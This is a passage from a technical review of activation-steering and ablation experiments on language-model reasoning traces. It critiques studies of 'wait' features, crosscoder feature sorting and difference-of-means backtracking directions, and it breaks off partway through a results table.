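A control direction also needs the same tuning as the real direction. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 11 tasks. With one fixed strength, their directions averaged 65.1 and random directions averaged 32.0. When they trained the strength to vary with the input, the averages rose to 86.5 and 72.4. Much of the success with the trained strengths came from learning how strongly to steer, which worked fairly well even along a random direction.

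For ablations, the control is to remove random features with similar activity. Hoang and colleagues selected nine features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that were regularly active during a task in which certain words in the prompt determine a label. Zeroing all nine at the last token of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 sets. They tested only examples the model normally got right, so an ablation could only lower the score. The gap between the selected and random features is still strong evidence that the selected features matter as a set.

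*ChainSearch* (2026) steered attention heads chosen because their activations separated two classes of reasoning well. On 512 test problems, steering these heads had no consistent advantage over steering randomly chosen ones.

### General damage, sign and strength

Whether tests on unrelated tasks reveal damage depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. Raj accepted only intervention strengths that appeared to keep scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set margin of normal. With a margin of three percentage points, accuracy on 64 grade-school mathematics questions still fell by 10.2 points on average, although the decline was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Hsu and colleagues steered models toward one task and tested them on all 11. Scores on a broad test of instruction-following hardly changed, while scores on some narrower tasks fell considerably more. Experiments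 on reasoning traces could usefully include arithmetic that needs no backtracking, because damage to arithmetic would lower accuracy even if the model checked its work as usual.

Reversing the sign of the steering can reveal that an apparent effect comes from the text breaking down. When Jung and colleagues steered a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model at eight times their base strength, one sign lowered the share of the target events by 11.7 points and the opposite sign lowered it by 13.9. The text had broken down in 22 and 29 of the 30 stories, respectively. If they had tested only the sign meant to reduce these events, the result would have looked like successful suppression. In the sycophancy test by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, steering along the direction raised the score by 4.2 and steering against it lowered the score by 3.9.

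Testing several steering strengths can also expose mistakes in the analysis. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering seemed to raise the error rate from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. The higher figure came from pooling three equally large groups of examples, two with almost no errors and one with errors in about 94% of cases. The pooled error rate is about 31% with or without steering. Within each group, the error rate stayed flat across strengths from −10 to +10, and steering along a random direction gave the same result.

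Another control is to use prompts where the behaviour would be a mistake. Luo and colleagues paired questions in which the user holds a false belief with versions in which the user is right. In all four tests, steering made models more likely to correct mistaken users. In three, it also made models more likely to contradict users who were right, so the steering direction may have promoted disagreement in general. A supposed error-detecting feature should also be tested on both correct and incorrect answers, because a feature that merely promotes doubt would pass a test that used only incorrect ones.

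### The route through written words

If a model double-checks its work after an activation is edited, the edit may have caused the check directly, or it may have made the model write "Wait", which then prompted the check.

Let E be 1 if the experimenter makes the edit and 0 otherwise, let W be 1 if the next word is "Wait" and 0 otherwise, and let B be the event that a check follows. The total effect leaves the choice of word to the model:

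total effect = P(B | do(E = 1)) − P(B | do(E = 0)).

To separate the routes, the experimenter also sets W by inserting or forbidding the word, both with and without the edit. The table gives made-up probabilities of a check in the four cases.

| | "Wait" forbidden | "Wait" inserted |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Edit | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Suppose the model, when its output is not forced, writes "Wait" in 20% of runs without the edit and 70% with it. Checks then follow in 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 20% of unedited runs and 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 55% of edited runs. The total effect of the edit is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35.

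The direct effect is what the edit adds while "Wait" stays as frequent as normal:

0.2 × (0.70 − 0.60) + 0.8 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.10.

The word-mediated effect is what the additional "Waits" would do in an unedited model:

(0.7 − 0.2) × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.25.

In this example the two terms add up to the total. If the edit also changed how strongly the model responds to "Wait", the total would include a third term for the interaction. If both rows of the table were identical, the edit would act only by making "Wait" more likely. Steering would still make checks more frequent, but a researcher could get the same result by typing the word.

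The experimenter can let the model sample the next token at a fixed point in a trace. Whether a continuation begins with "Wait" then depends only on the random draw. Comparisons across different points or problems are confounded by difficulty, because a model is more likely to write "Wait" where the problem is hard. An experimenter who forbids the word must also block common substitutes such as "Hmm", since the model may write one of those instead and check anyway.

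Steering at every token can affect the model's later behavior through any part of the text it has already written. One test is to give the unedited model a partial trace written under steering, as plain text, and let it continue. Any change that persists must come from the text.

Blocking "Wait" and its synonyms may not remove all of an intervention's effect through the text, because text can carry an effect without any obvious marker word. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gave models hints about the answer and separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the written reasoning. The reasoning carried part of the effect even when it did not mention the hint.

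Separating two routes inside the model is harder. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered confidence at four strengths in each direction and measured how often models declined to answer. It used a statistical mediation analysis to test whether steering changed the confidence itself or the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Experimenters cannot set a decision rule as easily as they can insert a word, so separating these two routes depends more on statistical assumptions.

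### Experiments that change only the text

Changing the opening word of a trace can greatly change its length, structure and accuracy, without any edit to the activations. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) showed this by starting traces for the same questions with different words, such as "Okay", "Let" and "To".

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested the effect of written doubt directly. Four ordinary instruction-following models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. A judge model located the first wrong step in each failed solution. On a standard test set, the judge had found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions. Theron cut each solution off after the wrong step, replaced the model's stated confidence with 95% or 10%, and let the model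 continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own confidence figures and added a sentence that began with "Wait" and identified the step as wrong.

The comparison between 95% and 10% is well controlled because the two insertions differ only in the number. The table shows what percentage of continuations reached the correct answer and what percentage backtracked.

| Model | Correct: 95% | Correct: 10% | Correct: "Wait" | Backtracked: 95% | Backtracked: 10% | Backtracked: "Wait" |
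|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 3.8 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 17.3 | 33.9 | 18.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 20.5 | 44.5 | 23.0 |

Written doubt raised both outcomes in all four models, and correct answers rose by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Matching the format of the replacements mattered most for Phi-4. It backtracked in 0.5% of continuations when its own confidence figures were left in place, and even the confident replacement raised that rate by 20 percentage points. Comparing the 10% figure with the untouched text would have attributed that increase to doubt as well.

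The "Wait" sentence produced the most correct answers in every model, but in three of them it led to less backtracking than the 10% figure. This is probably because the inserted sentence already marked the change of course, so the model could go straight to the repair. For the same reason, a steering experiment that counts backtracking phrases might miss repairs.

Theron also inserted doubt after correct steps. Inserting a stated confidence of 10% instead of 95% lowered the share of solutions that stayed correct by 3.5 to 18.1 points, so the models responded to doubt whether or not there was an error. They also showed little sign of detecting errors, since their own stated confidence at the first wrong step averaged 95% or more. A feature that made such a model express doubt could therefore produce backtracking, and even corrections, without carrying any information about errors.

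Hwang and colleagues instead suppressed words that were more probable in traces with wrong answers, choosing them separately for each model. For the R1-Distill model, these were mainly "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If", and suppressing them lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 81.0% to 77.3%. Suppressing words that were more probable in correct traces, such as "Therefore" and "Let", lowered it only to 80.2%. In s1.1-32B, suppressing the words associated with wrong answers slightly raised accuracy, from 70.2% to 71.2%. "Wait" and the words grouped with it may therefore help R1-Distill reach correct answers but help s1.1-32B little. Because the words were suppressed as a group, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of "Wait". Hwang and colleagues say that this would require interventions on individual "waits".

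Given these results, any feature that raises the probability of "wait" could plausibly act through the word-mediated route. But Theron's models were not trained as reasoning models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in models that write long traces. Few steering experiments report all four cells needed to separate the routes.

### Screening thousands of features

Experiments on features usually begin with a search through many candidates, which can turn up large effects by chance. Suppose that none of the 32,768 features in a crosscoder affects checking, and that random variation between prompts gives each measured effect a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest measured effect will still be about four points, but that feature's expected effect on new prompts is zero. Testing every feature at the usual 5% significance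 level would flag about 1,600 of them.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces it to using the same data for selection and evaluation, and lists feature selection among the places where it occurs. It also exaggerates effects that are real. If true effects vary around zero with variance τ² and the measurement noise has variance σ², a feature with measured effect m has an expected true effect of

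m × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the two variances are equal, the true effect is on average half the measured one.

The remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) ranks SAE features by a predicted score, then tests the selected ones on fresh text alongside random features with similar expected effects. For reasoning traces, each problem should appear in only one of the two sets, because passages from one trace share a problem and much of their wording. Jung and colleagues applied the same principle to their classifier data, keeping all samples from a story in the same part.

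Their steering test separated model selection from testing less cleanly. They chose the model for the main experiment because steering had worked on it in a pilot with 30 random seeds, and the main experiment's 100 seeds included those 30. This probably matters little because the effects were large, but the main experiment is not an independent replication.

How much an effect shrinks on new questions depends on how wide the search was and how noisy the measurements were. Raj's average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Raj searched a limited number of layers and strengths, usually with 68 to 300 questions per behaviour. But of 24 interventions that met the strictest limit on lost accuracy during selection, only nine met it on new questions, although Raj notes that the cautious statistical criterion may explain part of this.

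How features are selected also affects how the results can be interpreted. Hoang and colleagues selected features by how regularly they were active, so they did not directly favour features whose removal lowered accuracy. Troitskii and colleagues selected features by their estimated effect on the probability of "wait". This selection would partly account for a later change in that probability, even on new prompts, so the model's behaviour after "wait" is a more independent test.

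## Steering features found through the word "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues searched the 32,768 features of their layer-15 crosscoder for those that influence whether the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill Llama model writes "wait". They then steered the model with these features to see how its reasoning changed. They conclude that many of the features matter for reasoning and give rise to restarting, recall, uncertainty and double-checking. Their causal evidence consists of steered continuations of one prompt and a test of four features on 100 mathematics problems.

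### From 32,768 features to 100

Venhoff and colleagues had released 500 traces that the same model wrote on ten kinds of problem, and 193 of them contained "wait". Troitskii and colleagues cut traces off just before the word and used attribution to score how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait". They kept the 50 features that most strongly promoted the word and the 50 that most strongly suppressed it.

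Troitskii and colleagues describe the scoring differently in their preprint and in the version published at the EMNLP conference. In the preprint, a feature's score is its effect on the probability of "wait" at the last token, averaged over 620 traces. In the conference version, it is the effect on the logarithm of that probability, summed over a window of tokens. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3, so this version gives more weight to passages where "wait" was unlikely. The two methods could select different features, and comparing their rankings would show how much the selection depends on the scoring method.

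Every passage in the search ends just before the model wrote "wait", so the suppressors on the list are active features that made the word less likely but didn't prevent it. A feature that reliably prevents "wait" would be most active in passages where the model carries on without it, and the search did not include such passages. Cheng and colleagues tested their confidence direction on a more balanced set of 500 positions. Half follow the last answer a model proposes, where a backtracking word comes next in about 2% of cases or fewer. The other half follow earlier proposals, where one comes next at least half the time. Scoring the crosscoder features at both kinds of position could reveal features that reliably prevent "wait".

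A feature can also suppress "wait" by promoting something else. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so a feature that makes "Let me start over" or "Therefore" more likely makes "wait" less likely, just as a feature that discourages second thoughts would. This may be why Troitskii and colleagues found the suppressors more varied than the promoters. Some suppressors were active where the model restarts, and others where it finishes. Feature 1565 was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and feature 32252 on final answers to mathematics problems.

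In another check that supports this, Troitskii and colleagues inserted each feature's vector while the model processed a prompt asking it to continue a pattern of repeated words, such as "cat cat". Given such a prompt, the model tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents. Its predictions, averaged over the 50 promoters, favoured "Wait" and related tokens, while those for the suppressors showed no clear pattern.

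Even a perfect list of features that promote "wait" would mix two behaviours. Hwang and colleagues found that "wait" tends to reopen the problem before the answer settles and to introduce a check afterwards. Averaging over all passages hides this difference, and a feature that promotes only checks could be left off the list if most of the passages come from earlier in the reasoning. Scoring the features separately on passages from before and after the answer settles would fix this.

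### What the model wrote under steering

For the steering experiment, Troitskii and colleagues used only the problem about three primes that add up to 100. They started at the token before the first "Wait" and steered at layer 15 for up to 200 new tokens. They tested 100 features at ten strengths (±0.5, ±0.75, ±1, ±1.25 and ±1.5), which produced 1,000 continuations. The paper prints eight of them, two for each of four features.

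| Feature | Selected as | Strength | Label in the paper | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 | Suppressor | 1.25 and 1.5 | Go to initial approach | Repeated proposals to go back or start over |
| 31748 | Promoter | 1.25 and 1.5 | Random knowledge recall | Claims to remember something, then unrelated topics |
| 188 | Suppressor | 1.25 and 1.5 | Uncertainty | "I don't know" in a loop |
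| 25929 | Suppressor | 1.0 | Conclusion | A short argument and the end of the reasoning |
| 25929 | Suppressor | −1.25 | Re-trying | A check for solutions without 2 |

At strength 1.5, feature 744 produced six sentences in a row that propose going back or starting over, but none leads to new work on the problem. At 1.25, the model at least restates that it was trying to find three primes, which is how a real restart might begin. The feature clearly brings out the language of restarting, but the printed texts end before showing whether the model ever solves the problem from the beginning.

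The texts for feature 31748 match their label even less. At strength 1.5 the model writes that it has remembered a question about "Goldlerian Numbers", which seem to be invented, and then breaks off into fragments about primes and words. At 1.25 it moves from three prime numbers to a "tip of the week", the latest news and a study about the US government. Neither text contains a fact that could help with the problem. The paper's figure labels this "random" knowledge recall, while the abstract lists it as "recalling prior knowledge", which suggests something more useful than what the model wrote. An experimenter could test for recall by using questions that depend on a known fact and measuring whether steering makes the model state that fact more often.

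Steering with feature 188 made the model write "I don't know" nine times in just over 50 words. At first it writes that it doesn't know something about the problem, such as how to find the other two primes, but by the end it repeats the phrase without saying what it doesn't know. An unsure person might name the doubtful step or try to resolve it. The steered model does neither, so the feature could just as well promote the phrase itself as express uncertainty.

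The most coherent text comes from feature 25929 at strength 1.0. The model writes that three odd primes cannot add up to 100, so one of them must be 2, and then ends its reasoning. It also writes that its solution is the only one, which is false because 31 and 67 add up to 98, just as 19 and 79 do. The figure cuts off the unsteered trace before the reasoning ends, so it does not show how much earlier the steered model finished.

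When steered with feature 25929 with the sign reversed, the model asked whether there might be a solution without 2. Of the printed steered texts, this one comes closest to double-checking. But the unsteered model made the same check at the same point, also starting with "Wait", so the example gives hardly any evidence that the feature causes double-checking. A better test would start from a point where the unsteered model moves on without checking.

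Most of the promoters that Troitskii and colleagues discuss had a simpler effect. Positive steering often led quickly to "WaitWaitWait" or "wait wait wait", and negative steering removed the word. The researchers guess that these features contribute to the word itself, but find it unclear whether they can trigger any particular kind of reasoning. Several other features made the model wrap up when steered one way and reason for longer when steered the other.

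The paper does not count how many of the 100 features produced each behaviour, so readers cannot tell how typical the eight printed texts are. Eight striking texts out of 1,000 could turn up even if most features only disturbed the output. Researchers could steer each feature at many positions in many traces, as Cheng and colleagues did with their direction, and mix the outputs with unsteered text. Raters who don't know which feature produced which text could then sort the texts by behaviour. If a feature causes restarting, most of its texts should end up in the same group on most problems.

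### A very large edit

At strength 1.5, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, the new activation is √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 times as long as the old one, and it lies 56° from the old activation but only 34° from the feature's direction. The feature therefore outweighs everything else the model had computed at that token. Since this happens at every new token, loops and fragments in the output are unsurprising.

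Troitskii and colleagues also steered at strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, but the printed texts and the plot of their main measurement cover only strengths of 1.0 and above. Showing the results at the weaker strengths would help. A better test would be to limit each feature to the highest strength it reaches in ordinary traces and check whether restarts or doubts still become more frequent.

The main measurement was the number of characters before the first "wait". Positive steering should reduce this number for promoters and increase it for suppressors. Positive steering with suppressors delayed "wait" considerably, as expected, but steering with promoters also delayed it slightly, which Troitskii and colleagues attribute to steering too strongly. They nevertheless write in the conference version that the results match their expectations, a statement that does not appear in the preprint.

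The choice of starting point may explain part of this result. "Wait" is the next word in the original trace, so the distance was already zero and the average for promoters could only stay there or rise. Starting earlier in the trace would allow the distance to fall as well as rise.

Oversteering is also plausible. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), a report by the interpretability company Goodfire on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, describes features that lose their effect when steered too strongly, including one for answering quickly. The model first returns to its original behaviour, and its text becomes incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hypothesises that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects course, but had not studied the pattern systematically. Measuring the distance to "wait" at closely spaced strengths, starting well below 0.5, would show whether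 the promoters bring the word forward at low strengths and delay it at higher ones.

At strength 1.25, the printed texts for the suppressor features 744 and 188 both open with "Wait", the word these features are supposed to make less likely. At 1.5, they open with "Let me" and "I don't know". This fits the idea that the features favour other phrases, which displace "wait" only when the steering is strong enough.

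### The test on 100 mathematics problems

The second experiment used new problems, which made it a fairer test because the features had been chosen for their effect on one prompt. Troitskii and colleagues ran the model on MATH500, which contains 500 competition problems, and it answered 86% correctly. They then selected 100 problems whose traces contained "wait", 81 of which the model had solved. They steered with each of the four features from the table at strength 1.5 for the first 100 tokens, and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to rate how well the steered text matched the intended behaviour on a scale from 1 to 100.

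| Feature | Intended behaviour | Accuracy | Median change in length | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% | – | – |
| 188 | Uncertainty | 84% | +429 tokens (28%) | 83 |
| 744 | Restarting | 81% | +473 tokens (39%) | 58 |
| 25929 | Conclusion | 79% | +310 tokens (21%) | 31 |
| 31748 | Recall | 61% | +526 tokens (45%) | 36 |

With 100 problems, an accuracy near 81% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the first three features had no measurable effect on accuracy. The judge rated feature 188 a very strong match with uncertainty, but the model still solved as many problems as before. It recovered from any doubt the steering introduced in the first 100 tokens.

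Steering feature 31748 lowered accuracy by 20 points, too large a drop to be due to chance. Judging by the primes prompt, the model most likely strayed from the problem. Alternatively, more traces may have hit the 7,500-token limit before reaching a final answer, so they could not be marked correct. The median increase of 526 tokens does not show how many traces reached the limit. Counting those traces and comparing accuracy among only the finished ones would separate the two explanations.

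The result for feature 25929 conflicts with its label. Positive steering made the model conclude on the primes prompt, so it should have shortened the mathematics traces, but they became 21% longer. A strength of 1.5 may be too high for this feature, since the concluding text came from a strength of 1.0. In that case, the feature would resemble the quick-answer feature that Goodfire oversteered. Alternatively, the label may fit only the primes prompt. Repeating the test at strengths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 would help decide between these explanations.

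All four features lengthened the traces, although their labels describe quite different behaviours. A general disturbance would have the same effect, because the model has to return to the problem after 100 tokens of confused text. Those tokens account for at most 100 of the 310 to 526 extra ones, and the model wrote the rest after the steering had stopped. Giving the unsteered model the 100 steered tokens as plain text would test whether the words alone caused the extra length.

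The comparison also lacks a fresh baseline. The 81% comes from traces the researchers selected because they contained "wait", and such traces are probably longer than average. Since the model samples its words at random, a second unsteered run on the same problems would give somewhat different answers and probably shorter traces. That run would take no more compute than testing one more feature.

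The judge's scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. On its scale, 83 means a very strong match, 58 a moderate one, and 31 and 36 some correspondence but not a strong one. After reading some outputs, Troitskii and colleagues concluded that the judge's scores were too low and treated them as lower bounds. But the judge's instructions name the intended behaviour, which might raise the scores. Having the judge rate each text for all four behaviours, and rate unsteered text too, would show whether it can distinguish the behaviours from each other and steered text from unsteered text.

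### Direct ablations and random features

Troitskii and colleagues define a feature's contribution by an exact ablation but report only the gradient estimate. Checking the estimates against exact ablations would be practical. For 100 features in 620 passages, it would take 62,000 edited runs, each stopping after a single prediction. Because the edit affects only the last token from layer 15 onward, each run could reuse the computation before that point.

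Such ablations would also test whether the features are necessary for these behaviors, which the steering experiments do not establish. If zeroing feature 744 made restarts rarer in ordinary traces, that would be evidence that the model uses the feature to restart. Zeroing feature 188 could similarly test whether the model uses it to express doubt.

The study reports no random controls for either experiment. Random directions might also produce loops and changes of subject on the primes prompt at strength 1.5, or lengthen traces by a fifth or more on the mathematics problems. Testing random directions of equal length and crosscoder features with similar activity but attribution scores near zero would cover most of the alternative explanations. With 20 of each, the mathematics test would require 4,000 traces from an 8-billion-parameter model. If the control texts also seemed to show restarting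 or doubt, that would suggest the labels depend more on the reader's interpretation than on what the features do.

### Features of the base model, the reasoning model or both

Troitskii and colleagues also asked where the "wait" features came from. They sorted them by the relative lengths of each feature's vectors for the two models:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖v_R‖ − ‖v_B‖) / max(‖v_R‖, ‖v_B‖)],

where v_R is the feature's vector for the reasoning model and v_B its vector for the base model. A value of 0 means that only the base model has the feature, 1 that only the reasoning model has it, and 0.5 that both vectors are equally long. For example, lengths of 1 and 0.1 give Δ = 0.95.

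The two models shared many of the promoters and suppressors. Some suppressors but no promoters belonged only to the base model, and more suppressors than promoters belonged only to the reasoning model. Troitskii and colleagues infer that reasoning training assigns a substantial number of features to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it.

In cautioning about this sorting, they cite work by Minder, Dumas and others on the type of crosscoder they used. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with its chat version and showed that crosscoder training can make a shared feature look new in two ways. The training penalty grows with the length of the feature's vectors for both models, so if a concept is weaker in the base model, the crosscoder may shrink that model's vector to zero and leave the concept in the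 reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept in the base model through a different combination of features.

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues calculate how much of a supposedly new feature's vector is needed to explain the base model's activations, and divide this by the amount needed for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Their crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed this test. The labels also failed a causal test, in which the researchers added chat-only features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. The half of the features with the highest Δ brought the output no closer to the chat model's than the other half did.

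A different training method worked much better. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of text instead of penalising vector lengths. In the same causal test, the half of the features with the highest Δ now closed 50% of the gap between the two outputs over the first nine tokens, while the other half closed 6%. Troitskii and colleagues could apply either remedy, and calculating the ratios for their 100 features would not require a new crosscoder.

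The suppressors that belong only to the base model are puzzling for another reason. By Minder and colleagues' cut-off, such a feature's vector is at most a fifth as long in the fine-tuned model as in the base model. Attribution uses the reasoning model's vector, so these features should score close to zero unless they are extremely active. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that these features lower the probability of "wait" because the base model never learned to write it in such places, but zeroing a vector that the reasoning model barely contains should not change much. Publishing the scores along with the ranking would show whether the weaker suppressors have any real effect. Steering cannot show this because it scales even a very short vector up to the chosen length.

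Even correct sorting would not show whether reasoning training created a feature because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a crosscoder cannot separate a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. A backtracking direction computed from the base model's activations also makes this reasoning model write "Wait", which is some reason to expect an old feature.

Troitskii and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They studied a single model family, they may have missed ways of reasoning that do not involve "wait", and they did not trace how features in different layers influence one another. Addressing the first two would require testing other models and using other starting points, such as the answer proposals that Cheng and colleagues used. The third should be easier to address because they already have crosscoders for layers 7, 15 and 23. They could zero a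 feature at layer 7 and measure whether feature 744 becomes less active at layer 15, and then whether the model restarts less often.

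## Steering with directions averaged from labelled passages

Troitskii and colleagues started from a word and worked out afterwards what their features do, but many other steering experiments on reasoning traces start from a behaviour. Researchers label the passages where a model backtracks or reflects, then steer with the difference between the mean activations in those passages and in the rest. This takes far less computing than a crosscoder and yields one direction per behaviour instead of thousands to search through. However, the direction includes everything that distinguishes the labelled passages from the rest, including their wording.

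### Six labels and a direction for each behaviour

Venhoff and colleagues applied this method to R1-Distill models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters in June 2025. The models attempted 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4o then split the reasoning traces into passages and gave each passage one of six labels: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. There was no label for double-checking, so GPT-4o had to give any check of a finished answer one of these six.

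For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage to capture the moment when the model switches to the behaviour. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset and rescaled the result to the length of the layer's average activation. This scale is roughly α = 1 in the units Troitskii and colleagues used, so these edits are large too.

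To choose a layer, the researchers used attribution to estimate how much the direction would change the next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence. Taken literally, the published formula would give zero everywhere, because it uses the slope of the divergence at the unedited activation, where the divergence is at its minimum and the slope is zero. The published scores are not zero, so the actual calculation must have differed in some detail. The scores peak in the middle layers, and the researchers steered at layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model and at layers 24 and 29 in the largest one.

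On 50 new tasks, adding the directions made backtracking, uncertainty and example testing more frequent, and subtracting them made these behaviours rarer. Venhoff and colleagues also steered another behaviour, adding knowledge, and give one example, a question about the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. The steered model recalls the four suits, the 13 cards in each and the formula for combinations. These facts are relevant, unlike the "tip of the week" that one of the crosscoder features produced, but the unsteered model recalls most of them too.

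As Cheng and colleagues point out, this study tests each direction only on the behaviour it came from, so it doesn't show how specific the directions are. The uncertainty and backtracking directions have a moderate positive cosine similarity, so adding one also adds some of the other. If the cosine were 0.4, for instance, an edit of length 10 along the backtracking direction would add 4 units along the uncertainty direction. Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless regard the two as fundamentally different mechanisms. Measuring how much each direction changes the other behaviours would test that more directly.

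The averages also include the labelled sentences themselves, many of which open with "Wait". The backtracking direction may therefore mostly encode that word, and adding the direction may simply make the model write "Wait".

### A direction from before the backtracking starts

To avoid this problem, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, averaged activations from earlier in the text. They worked with the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill Llama and 300 prompts, and again GPT-4o labelled the sentences. Their direction is

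v = average of h(t − k) − average of h over the whole dataset,

where t is a token at which backtracking starts and k is the number of tokens to step back. Steering at layer 10 worked best with k between 8 and 13, which usually reaches the beginning of the sentence before the backtracking. It worked better than k = 0.

At that point the model often has not finished the sentence it is about to abandon, so the direction cannot be a response to the word "Wait". A shared cause, such as a weak argument, could still explain both.

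Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, and computed a second direction from its activations. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as adding its own direction did. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues infer that reasoning training gave the model a new use for a signal the base model already computed.

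The inference is plausible, but the base model was given traces that the reasoning model had written, so it only had to detect something in the text. The measure also counts just two words, so a base model that changed its approach with "Actually, let's try" would score zero.

Counting keywords is also a rough measure for the reasoning model. The researchers judged about 83% of the sentences containing the keyword to be backtracking. GPT-4o labelled 63% of them as backtracking without steering and only 48% at the highest strength in this comparison, partly because it labelled some backtracking as uncertainty. Keyword counts probably overstate the effect of strong steering somewhat.

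The direction clearly outperformed five other edits that Ward and colleagues tried: adding the average activation, adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve), enlarging the existing activation, and steering with directions averaged from deductions and from restatements of the task. Unexpectedly, the noise also made the model write "wait" more often, and in the outputs the researchers read, the text stayed coherent and the model backtracked more. Perhaps the model has learned to reconsider when its activations are unusual, which is close to what Goodfire suspected of R1 under strong steering. If so, only the part of the effect that exceeds the effect of noise is due to the direction itself.

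A direction could also produce "wait" simply by raising that token's score directly. To test this, Ward and colleagues multiplied the direction by the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores (the logit lens). The base model's direction did not noticeably raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Directions from late layers did, but they steered less well. This test rules out only a direct effect on the scores. Later layers may still turn the added direction into a higher score for "Wait", and writing that word may then cause the change of approach.

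### What it means that the direction is active almost everywhere

Ward and colleagues also measured how strongly the direction is present in ordinary traces. In the cases they examined, it was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking began where it was absent.

The direction's strength poorly predicts where backtracking starts, which weakens the claim that the direction drives backtracking. Steering shows that adding enough of the direction makes this model backtrack, but not that the model backtracks in ordinary traces because the direction is strong at that moment. If that were the only cause, the direction's strength should predict the starting points well.

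The constant activity is partly a result of how it was measured, so it is weaker evidence against the direction being a trigger for backtracking than it seems. The average activation was subtracted first, which makes the projection onto any direction average zero. Unless the values are very skewed, about half of all tokens will then have a positive projection, but fewer than 2% of sentences contain backtracking. If every positive value counted as activity, even a perfect trigger would therefore seem active in far too many places. A better test is whether the highest values come just before backtracking, which case studies cannot settle.

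The model sometimes backtracks when the direction is not active, so something else must also be able to trigger backtracking. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model adds up. For example, suppose backtracking starts when three signals sum to more than 10, and the direction is the first. If the first signal is at 4, the model backtracks only when the other two add up to more than 6, so the direction is often active without backtracking. If the other two add up to 11, the model backtracks without the direction. Steering that adds 12 to the first signal triggers backtracking by itself. This would also explain why moderate steering worked and weak steering did not.

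On that account, the direction does cause backtracking, but steering exaggerates how much of it the direction normally causes. The observations would fit equally well if the direction had no effect at its ordinary strength and triggered backtracking only when an experimenter amplified it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to remove the direction from unsteered traces and see whether backtracking becomes less frequent.

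### A base model that borrows the reasoning model's timing

If base models already contain some of the parts, it should be possible to make one reason by activating those parts at the right moments. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a hybrid model. Its directions were trained rather than averaged, which makes them a stronger tool than a difference of means but means the experiment tests that method less directly.

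The method first trains a very small SAE on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's traces, which sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, it then trains a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the reasoning model's next token more likely. When the hybrid runs, both models read the text so far, but the base model writes every token. It is steered only when the two models disagree on the next token. In that case, the SAE identifies the category from the reasoning model's activation, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations at a strength set by a small network.

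The result is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base).

The table gives the accuracy on MATH500 for four of the nine pairs, in percent.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
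| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |
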